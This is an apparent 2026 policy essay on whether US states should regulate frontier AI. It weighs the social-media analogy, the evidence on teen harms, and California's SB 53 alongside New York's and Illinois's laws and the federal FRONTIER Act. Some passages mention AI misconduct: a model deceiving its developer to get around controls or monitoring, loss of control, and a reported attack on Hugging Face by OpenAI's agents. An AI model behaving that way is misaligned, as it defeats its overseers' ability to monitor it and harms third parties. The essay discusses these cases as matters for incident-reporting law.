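| Coxon, October 2026 | Loss of control over AI | New York City, whose council he was addressing |
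| Belli, November 2026 | Chatbot harms and privacy | Governments in general |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart, December 2026 | Privacy, market power and safety | Congress, through a new agency |

Of the eleven, only Wiener and Coxon were clearly asking a government below the federal level to act on frontier risk. The sample is not random, but it includes some of the best-known uses of the comparison with social media. A legislator who quotes one of the others in support of a state frontier law would still have to explain why a state should act on frontier risk.

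### The opposite lesson from the 1990s

Opponents of early regulation look at the same decades and conclude that restraint worked. The podcaster Chad Law praises the "Internet Truce" of the 1990s, in which a Republican Congress and a Democratic president did not pretend to know what the internet would become. He says America built the internet companies while Europe imposed rules, and he wants Congress to pass a similar truce for AI. The reasoning is that nobody can write good rules for uses nobody has thought of yet, so a government should leave people room to discover those uses.

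Critics of Section 230 accept part of this history. Schonander and MacCarthy acknowledge that the law is widely credited with making the modern internet possible. The Townhall columnist agrees that it helped the internet grow, but objects that a law meant for a young industry still protects trillion-dollar companies. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the benefits of light regulation to American companies were worth the harm.

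The contrast with Europe is weaker than it looks because, as Schonander and MacCarthy note, Europe soon adopted a similar exemption from liability. If immunity had been enough to produce giant internet companies, Europe should have more of them. Looser American privacy rules may have helped, but investors willing to take large risks and a single national market probably did too.

Congress also limited the states in the 1990s, when it passed Section 230, which overrode inconsistent state law. Opponents of state AI laws can fairly cite this as a precedent for early federal preemption. Supporters can reply that Section 230 is still in force thirty years later, so an early federal mistake can last a long time.

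Other opponents think lawmakers have been too hasty about social media. R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* argues that bills on Section 230, algorithms and age checks are poorly matched to the harms they target and could wipe out whole kinds of business. It concedes that few such bills had passed in the United States. The state age-check laws that judges blocked support its complaint better than anything Congress did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes the more general belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking.

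Opponents also distrust companies that ask for regulation. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 he was ready to work on reform. He also admitted that complying with more rules "just might be harder for a smaller company getting started". Five years later, Durbin told Altman and a witness from IBM that he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them.

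The Los Angeles Times editorial doubted that technology leaders' offers to accept regulation were sincere, because they had welcomed regulation before and then lobbied fiercely. Reason's concern is that the offers are sincere, and that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The high thresholds in frontier laws exempt most of those rivals.

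## Where the comparison with social media holds and fails

The argument from social media to AI depends on every one of its premises. A legislator who rejects any of them may still have good reasons to regulate frontier AI early, but those reasons cannot rest on the comparison with social media.

### Did governments wait?

Governments were slow to protect teenagers on social media, but Congress acted early on online platforms when it passed Section 230 in 1996. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas of metaphors for AI, describes the immunity the law gives platforms as a cornerstone of the big platforms' business model. On that view, the mistake was a bad early law that limited what states could do without setting any safety duties.

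Supporters of early rules can reply that Section 230 still left room for state laws that nobody wrote. Both accounts seem partly right. The history is more useful for opposing preemption than for promoting a particular state bill, because it gives state legislators a reason to distrust any federal law that displaces state rules before federal duties begin, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would.

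### Did the platforms cause the harm?

The best-known case against the platforms comes from Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the platforms are safe for a teenager who uses them today, and the second is whether their spread caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety during the 2010s.

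Some of the harm is direct, and hardly anyone disputes it. In 2022 Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release a victim's sexual images. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week.

The academic dispute is about depression and anxiety. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Skeptics point to analyses, cited in the 2025 review *Connected but at Risk*, in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Both figures can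 be true, because the average association across light users, heavy users and every kind of screen can be near zero while a minority does much worse.

Neither figure shows what causes what, since unhappy teenagers may go online more. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a 2026 analysis of American data, found a small link with problems such as anxiety and depression, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other differences between children. A small link with behavior problems remained.

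Studies that follow the same teenagers for years should help, but their results conflict. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, surveyed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester once a year for three years, starting at about age twelve and a half. They found no evidence that pupils who used social media more than usual in one year had more internalizing symptoms the next, according to Social Media Today's *Large Scale Studies Fail to Link Social Media Use to Teen Harms*. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) instead compared heavier with lighter users among 1,195 students in Melbourne. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 students a year later, with a margin of error from 2.7 to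 9.9. The risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13.

The Manchester method controls for lasting differences between pupils, such as a difficult home, but it would miss harm to a pupil whose use was heavy every year. The Melbourne method can detect that harm, but an unmeasured difference between students may look like an effect of social media.

Experiments avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to cut back on social media or carry on as usual. After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe*, an update from Haidt's research group, gives results from the two largest reviews. Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 trials and found that cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Lopes and colleagues, some of whom belong to Haidt's group, found reductions of 0.21 and 0.27 across 35 studies. A reduction of 0.2 standard deviations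 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for symptoms to about the 42nd.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he included breaks of a day or two, which tend to make people feel worse, and that the longer trials in his own data show a benefit of 0.156. Ferguson still disagrees, and in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) he calls the predictive value of time on social media "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another recent review that found no effect from quitting entirely.

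Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7 percent of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, the share would drop to about 5 percent, a fall of roughly a third. This calculation assumes everyone benefits equally, and they probably don't. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study in which 479 Dutch teenagers answered questions every day for 100 days. For almost 60 percent of them, more use went with mostly worse outcomes. The association was generally negative for TikTok and YouTube but neutral or positive for WhatsApp and Snapchat.

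Most of the experiments also left out the age group that most bans target. *We cannot ban our way out of a youth mental health crisis* (Neff Lind, 2026) found that none had included anyone under 16. The British government ran a trial in May 2026 with 309 households and teenagers aged 13 to 17. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports better sleep, mood and concentration in all three groups, but every group had some restriction, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without restrictions.

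Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes a deeper objection to the trials on both sides. When one student quits for three weeks, her friends stay online and social life at her school still revolves around their phones. Haidt's claim is about a whole generation joining, which Felton argues could harm even teenagers who never opened an account. The best evidence on that scale comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges, one after another, between 2004 and 2006. Economists found that symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook reached a campus. That design captures effects on the whole group, but the subjects were college students, and the Facebook of 2004 was very different from TikTok.

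International evidence counts against blaming social media for all of the decline in young people's happiness in the West. Outside the West, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common there (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026, *Executive summary*).

Expert reviews have not settled the matter. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources. A legislator can say with confidence that the platforms exposed many children to harassment and exploitation, and she can say that heavy use probably worsens some teenagers' mental health. But researchers have not established that social media caused the mental health crisis.

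### Acting before proof

Haidt and Rausch think that governments should act on the balance of probabilities, as a civil jury does. In their view, needlessly making children wait until 16 for a social media account would be a much smaller mistake than doing nothing while millions of them suffer.

Their critics dispute the claim that a mistaken ban does little harm. Neff Lind points out that software that guesses ages from selfies makes more errors with young faces and people of color. Social Media Today also cites a study of more than 100,000 Australian teenagers in which moderate users did best and older boys who used no social media did worse than the heaviest users. Those boys may have been isolated for other reasons, but the result shows that legislators can't assume that keeping teenagers off the platforms is harmless.

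The same reasoning about errors supports an early frontier AI law if the law costs developers little. A state that wants the power to block releases needs stronger evidence, because a mistake would cost developers much more.

Delaying regulation helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. Researchers have had two decades, thousands of studies and billions of users to learn from on social media, and they still disagree about its effects, partly because companies controlled the best data. In 2020 Meta had a randomly chosen group of users leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work, dismissing the result as tainted by bad press about the company, and the public learned of the experiment only in November 2025, from documents in a lawsuit. A state that waits for evidence about frontier AI without requiring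 anyone to produce it could also wait a long time.

The difficulty of measuring social media's effects is also a problem for supporters of early rules, because it suggests that a state that passes an AI law may never find out whether the law worked.

### Would earlier state laws have helped?

If a state had required age checks and parental consent for social media in 2012, courts might well have blocked the law for years. Judges were still blocking such laws in 2025, and the 2012 law would have lacked the recent Supreme Court rulings that have helped other states.

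Florida's law, which covers only platforms with features such as infinite scrolling, has done better. But to write that law in 2012, legislators would have had to guess which features would matter. They would also have had trouble making it work. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes experiments in which researchers asked young adults to keep their social media use under 30 minutes a day, and only 10 percent managed it for even one week. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) reports that many families in the overnight curfew group said teenagers moved their use to earlier or later in the day. A platform can enforce a limit more strictly than a volunteer or a parent can, but some teenagers would still have found a way around it.

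An early law requiring companies to disclose internal safety research would have been more likely to help. The attorneys general who sued Meta already had the laws they needed but had lacked evidence of what the company knew. A disclosure law could have made Meta's 2020 experiment public up to five years sooner. A company that has to publish embarrassing research may stop doing it, but a legislature can reduce that problem by requiring companies to run the tests or by giving outside researchers access.

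Frontier AI laws raise a smaller free speech problem than the social media laws that judges blocked. An age check can keep people from reading and posting lawful speech, but requiring a developer to protect its model from thieves, or to tell the state when a model escapes a test environment, does not stop anyone from reading.

A duty to publish still raises a First Amendment problem, because it forces a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that requires developers to report facts about incidents and security is more likely to survive a challenge than one that requires their opinions on contested questions. Blocking a release is legally riskier than either, since a developer could argue that its model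 or the text it generates is protected speech, and courts have not settled that question. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so these risks are not a reason to prefer federal regulation.

### Is AI alike?

The table shows how the main differences between frontier AI and social media affect the arguments for regulating early and for having a state do it.

| How frontier AI differs | Case for acting early | Case for a state acting |
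|---|---|---|
| Rules can apply to a few developers without touching users | Stronger | Slightly stronger |
| The worst harm may give the public no warning | Stronger for disclosure, weaker for detailed safeguards | Weaker, except for disclosure |
| The technology changes faster | Stronger, but the law also goes out of date sooner | Slightly stronger |
| Harm could be sudden and permanent | Much stronger | Weaker |
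| Users depend on the product itself more than on a network of friends | About the same | About the same |
| Companies are asking for federal rules | Stronger | Mixed |

A handful of platforms dominate social media, so it differs less from frontier AI in the number of companies than it seems to. The more important difference is whom a law burdens. A mistake in a frontier AI law does less damage because the law places no requirements on users, whereas age checks on social media burden every user, including adults. Even a small state office can also read the reports of a few AI companies.

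Parents and doctors could see teenagers struggling with social media. In a 2025 Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 44 percent of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. But nobody outside an AI company can see that a model has become able to help build a weapon. Public pressure may therefore come only after a disaster, which is a reason to require disclosure early. Because the danger is hidden, state legislators also know less about which safeguards to demand, and the federal government has more of the secret knowledge they would need.

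AI is spreading and changing faster than social media did, so a government that takes a decade to respond will act at a later stage of the technology's development, but a detailed rule will also go out of date sooner. States may be better than Congress at revising their laws. Congress has amended Section 230 only slightly in thirty years, while Colorado replaced its AI Act after two, though with great difficulty.

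The most important difference is that frontier AI could cause sudden, permanent harm. Meta can still change its feeds, though too late for people who have already grown up with them, whereas nobody can reverse an engineered pandemic. Early action is therefore more urgent for AI than it ever was for social media, but the evidence for it is weaker because no such catastrophe has happened. The risk also strengthens the case for federal regulation, because the harm would cross state lines.

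An experiment with American college students shows how people became dependent on social media. They wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but the average student was willing to pay for a month in which most other students quit too. Students were staying partly because the others were there. Someone who stops using a chatbot does not lose her friends in the same way, but she may have come to rely on it for work or company. In 2025, Belli writes, OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model after some users reported feeling betrayed by the change in tone. Dependence is a good reason to regulate companion chatbots early. It matters less for a law about safety plans, which takes nothing away from users, unless the state wants the power to withdraw a model that people already rely on.

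AI companies have asked for rules sooner and more specifically than social media companies did. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because a federal agency supervises it under nearly a century of securities law.

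These requests make early regulation easier to pass, but the companies mostly want it to be federal. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked, the company promised to rewrite parts of it. A legislator can take this as a sign that a federal law is more likely, or as a warning that companies will use one to escape stricter state laws.

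AI companies have also added some protections sooner than social media companies did. NDTV reports that OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and didn't introduce them there until 2024. This weakens the prediction that AI companies will repeat the whole delay, though scrutiny of social media may have made them move faster. Teen accounts also don't address the risks of weapons or loss of control.

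The federal government has used export controls to restrict frontier AI, a power it did not use on social media feeds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. A state therefore isn't the only government able to respond to an emergency. But the public can't predict when a president will use this power, and a company can negotiate to have the restrictions lifted.

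### How the choice of comparison can mislead

In the LawAI review, Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI, including as a tool, a weapon, a brain and a new form of electricity. He does not think people can avoid such comparisons, or that one of them is correct. He warns of three dangers:

- One comparison can hide the others that a speaker might have chosen, each of which suggests different rules.
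- A comparison can leave out an important feature of the technology or suggest one that it lacks.
- People may stop trying to understand the technology on its own terms.

The choice of comparison can lead an audience to decide who should regulate AI before hearing any argument about it. Comparing AI to social media suggests a victim, usually a child, and remedies such as age checks and time limits. It also suggests that states should act, because state attorneys general won the largest settlement. If a speaker compares AI to nuclear weapons instead, the audience will think of spies, treaties and the federal government.

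The effect has limits. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favored tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law-and-order policies, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

A poor description of a technology does more lasting damage once legislators write it into a definition. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above fixed thresholds. Maas says this treated the technology as far too static. The 10^26 threshold in frontier AI laws could fail in the same way.

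### Questions for any argument from a past technology

1. Did the government act too late, or did it act early and badly?
2. How good is the evidence of harm, and how much of the harm would have happened without the technology?
3. Which particular rule would have helped, and could legislators have known enough at the time to write it?
4. Would courts have let the government enforce that rule?
5. Does the new technology share the feature that caused the harm?
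6. Would a different comparison, chosen just as fairly, point to another remedy or another level of government?

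## What the first frontier AI laws show so far

Both sides of the debate over state frontier AI laws made predictions that people can now start to check. Opponents expected states to write conflicting rules and drive up costs, while supporters expected other states and Congress to follow California. The evidence is still thin, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect.

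### What each side predicted

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the opponents' view in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, saying that with a patchwork of costly local policies, Americans would be "shooting ourselves in the foot" in their race with China. He also objected to Sacramento and Albany "dictating AI policy for the entire nation". These two problems can't both fully occur on the same subject, because if every state copies Sacramento, the rules don't conflict.

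Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) predicted in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, would impose costs outside the state that far outweighed the benefits inside it. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and published the paper on September 2, 2025, before legislators in both states had finished easing the requirements in their bills.

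Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Axios reports that Governor Hochul said New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

### Three laws, mostly one text

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles models that only its own staff use.

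A developer must also publish a short report on each new or substantially modified model, including its release date and intended uses. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months or so, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

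New York and Illinois adopted most of this. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* for New York, and on National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* for Illinois. Two differing terms are compatible if a company can satisfy both, usually by meeting the stricter one. They conflict if obeying one means breaking the other.

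| Term | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, but universities doing academic research are exempt | Same as California | Nearly identical |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same | Identical |
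| Report on each new model | By the time of release | Same | Same | Identical |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Compatible |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers | Compatible |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Yearly statement | Compatible |
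| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None | Yes | Compatible |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Compatible |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration and the ban on false statements; January 1, 2028 for most other duties | Compatible |

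None of these terms conflict. A company can meet all three states' ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state required developers to publish the details of a dangerous test and another required them to keep those details secret.

The state laws could still diverge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's regulator has broad power to write rules, which the California agency lacks. New York could therefore add requirements without new legislation. A pending Michigan bill would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, with a threshold as low as $5 million for a single model, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the bill passed, some developers would have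 duties only in Michigan.

California has already prevented a patchwork of local rules. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles therefore couldn't regulate those risks in the way the New York City Council has been considering.

### How New York's text moved toward California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Early drafts required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. The June version still set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

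Technology lobbyists then asked Hochul for a text closer to California's, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. When Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, she raised her own objection in a memorandum, writing that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026.

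The amendments replaced New York's definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Cutting the penalties did not make it easier to comply with both laws, because the size of a fine doesn't change what a company has to do. The lobbyists' argument for uniformity therefore explains the shared definitions much better than it explains the smaller penalties.

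Matching California's law also made New York's stricter in places. State bills had usually defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, but California lowered the number to 50 in its final text. New York adopted the lower number and, like California, covered the risk that a model escapes human control.

The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, kept several provisions that go beyond California's. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes's office, lists:

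- the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents;
- a duty to report once a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened;
- a dedicated office, which developers pay for, to enforce the law and write rules;
- the $3 million penalty for repeat violations.

The release also claims that New York makes developers describe their safety plans in more detail, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the two states' framework requirements are identical under the amended text. The new regulator will probably settle this when it reviews the first frameworks.

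Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened California's SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. For example, according to CSIS, they added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York therefore moved toward a standard that industry had already helped to weaken. Illinois adopted a stricter standard in July 2026, when it became the first state to require yearly audits. Both parties supported its bill, as did industry and safety advocates.

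### California's first year

Large developers publish safety frameworks, but little of that is due to SB 53. In the act's findings, the California legislature stated that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Twenty leading companies had also signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Under the law, a company that ignores its framework can now owe a penalty, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise. It can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the act's penalty clause doesn't cover them.

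A fair test would compare what companies disclosed before and after January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which CSIS cites, is a possible baseline. It found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as help with biological attacks. If a later index using the same method found six of seven, that would be some evidence that the laws had an effect, although pressure from customers or the federal government could also explain the increase.

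Nobody outside the state government can count the incidents that companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until 2027. That summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. Early in 2026, after the duty to report took effect, the office still had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

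The number may turn out to be low because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

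The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could probably count only as the fourth kind. Even that would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and on what the test was designed to provoke, and a lawyer could argue either side. A law meant to warn the state about dangerous models may therefore not have required a report on the year's best-known incident.

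There seems to be no published evidence of any penalty under SB 53, or of what the law has cost a developer. There may still have been investigations and costs, since the attorney general can investigate in private and companies rarely publish their legal bills. There is also no good evidence that the law has made any developer more careful. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, which is the kind of caution the law is meant to encourage, but nothing suggests SB 53 was the reason.

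Outsiders can't be sure which companies the law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can check who is covered.

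On September 18, 2026, without waiting for those recommendations, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). SB 53 gives no agency broad power to write rules for frontier developers, so the agencies may need new legislation to go much further than the act does. If they go further, California's rules could diverge from the text that New York and Illinois copied.

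### What reappears in the federal bills

The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have made the states' approach to frontier models national, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has much in common with the state laws:

| Provision in the FRONTIER Act | Where it appeared earlier |
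|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | President Biden's 2023 executive order, then state bills |
| Published safety frameworks | Companies' own practice and the Seoul commitments, then state laws |
| Catastrophe defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53, then New York and Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | Illinois SB 315, and earlier drafts in California and New York |
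| Federal power to stop a model's development or release | None of the three state laws |

The federal definition of catastrophe is the best sign of copying. Like SB 53, it sets the threshold at 50 deaths, although earlier state bills used 100 and the subject gives no particular reason to choose 50. It also lists nearly the same dangers as SB 53, in similar words. Its drafters probably consulted one of the state laws.

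The copied wording shows where the drafters found their language, but the bill might have been written even if the states had not acted. Obernolte studied AI before he went into politics. He had been trying for several years to create a framework for regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). He could have produced a similar bill by drawing on company frameworks or the Seoul commitments.

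CSIS attributes the resemblance among frontier rules in general to "coevolution", meaning governments and companies influenced each other as they developed their rules. Many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto and was vice chair of another group on the European code. The same few companies commented on nearly all the drafts, and Anthropic published a model framework for legislators. Texts with the same advisers can be similar even if neither led to the other.

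The June draft included outside audits a month before Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, so Obernolte and Trahan can't have taken the idea from the signed law, although they might have taken it from the bill. The states' influence on the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much clearer, because its sponsors named all three state laws as targets.

### Are the laws too weak?

The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors light regulation, reviews the three laws favorably. John Bailey, who wrote its report, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He also likes that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

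Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that opposed the June draft's preemption, thinks SB 53 is too weak to be a national standard. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework. Officials have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

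This criticism also applies to New York's law, though the state's new office could do some of the checking. It applies less to Illinois's law, which from 2028 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety and publish a redacted account of the findings. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the act and has good internal controls. A company with an undemanding framework could still pass, because the act lets companies set most of their own standards.

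If California relies on whistleblowers, it matters which employees the law protects. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's special protections to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that her company has violated SB 53. She has less protection if she reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule, which could easily happen because SB 53 sets so few rules.

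Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a position between Bailey and the critics. *Trust but Verify*, their report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They think California still needs to build up independent testing, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. In November 2026, they listed questions the state had yet to settle, including how detailed frameworks should be. They know the law well but are not fully independent of it. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the report that the law's approach is based on, and one contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

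A fourth state that copied SB 53 word for word would also copy its weaknesses, most of which are limits on what the state can verify. It could gain more by adopting Illinois's audits or New York's dedicated office, neither of which conflicts with California's law.

### What each prediction has earned

The prediction of conflicting rules has been wrong so far for frontier AI, but it may prove more accurate for subjects such as companion chatbots and hiring, where state laws are much less uniform. State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills on these and other subjects in 2026, according to Mondaq. Thierer's other complaint, that California would set policy for the country, has proved more accurate. Supporters of SB 53 wanted that to happen, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it is bad.

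Opponents also argue that a patchwork of state laws can be a burden even if the laws don't conflict. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin worries about a "50-state tollbooth problem". Merchants on the Rhine in medieval Germany had to stop and pay one toll after another, and the tolls added up even if each was small. New York's charge on developers is a toll of this kind. The problem is minor with three states, but it would grow with every state that created its own regulator.

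Nobody has shown that the laws drove investment away. Total AI investment can't settle the question, because companies may be investing more for other reasons. The industry support for Illinois's bill suggests that large developers do not expect such duties to cost them much, but it is weak evidence about smaller companies.

Supporters predicted that other states would adopt California's approach, and two have. The states reached a common standard partly because it requires little of companies. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while bills close to what companies already did became law. The prediction about Congress is only half fulfilled. Two members have put much of the states' text into a federal bill, but Congress has not passed it.

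## Writing a state law that can give way, or waiting with a plan

A state that wants to regulate frontier AI can pass a law written to give way to a federal one, or it can wait and use the time to prepare. Either way, its lawyers have to start with what courts allow, because a judge can block a state law long before Congress overrides it.

### What the Constitution leaves to a state

Existing federal law is a small obstacle to a state frontier AI law. Because there is no federal frontier AI statute, an opponent would have to show that the state law conflicts with some older federal law. A conflict could arise if a state made a developer publish technical details that federal export controls require it to protect. California's SB 53 avoids this by letting developers redact what they publish to protect national security or to obey other laws. A state writing its own publication requirement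 should copy that exception.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made the limit on burdening interstate commerce easier for states to satisfy. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban in practice governs farms in places like Iowa. Pork producers argued that a state may not control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a rule that would almost automatically strike down state laws with such effects. Courts mainly ask whether a state favors its own businesses over outsiders, and California treated all pork alike.

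A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the Pike test, named after a 1970 case, if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but only 5 to 4. Three justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, while six wanted to keep the test in some form.

This test could be awkward for a small state. Most of the benefit of a Utah frontier law would go to people elsewhere, so Utah could show few local benefits to set against the costs. Utah's legislature can help the state's lawyers by recording how a catastrophe could reach Utahns and by keeping compliance costs low. The law should also cover only developers that offer their models in the state. xAI complained in its suit over Colorado's AI Act that the act applied to any system affecting even one Coloradan,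 wherever the developer built it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

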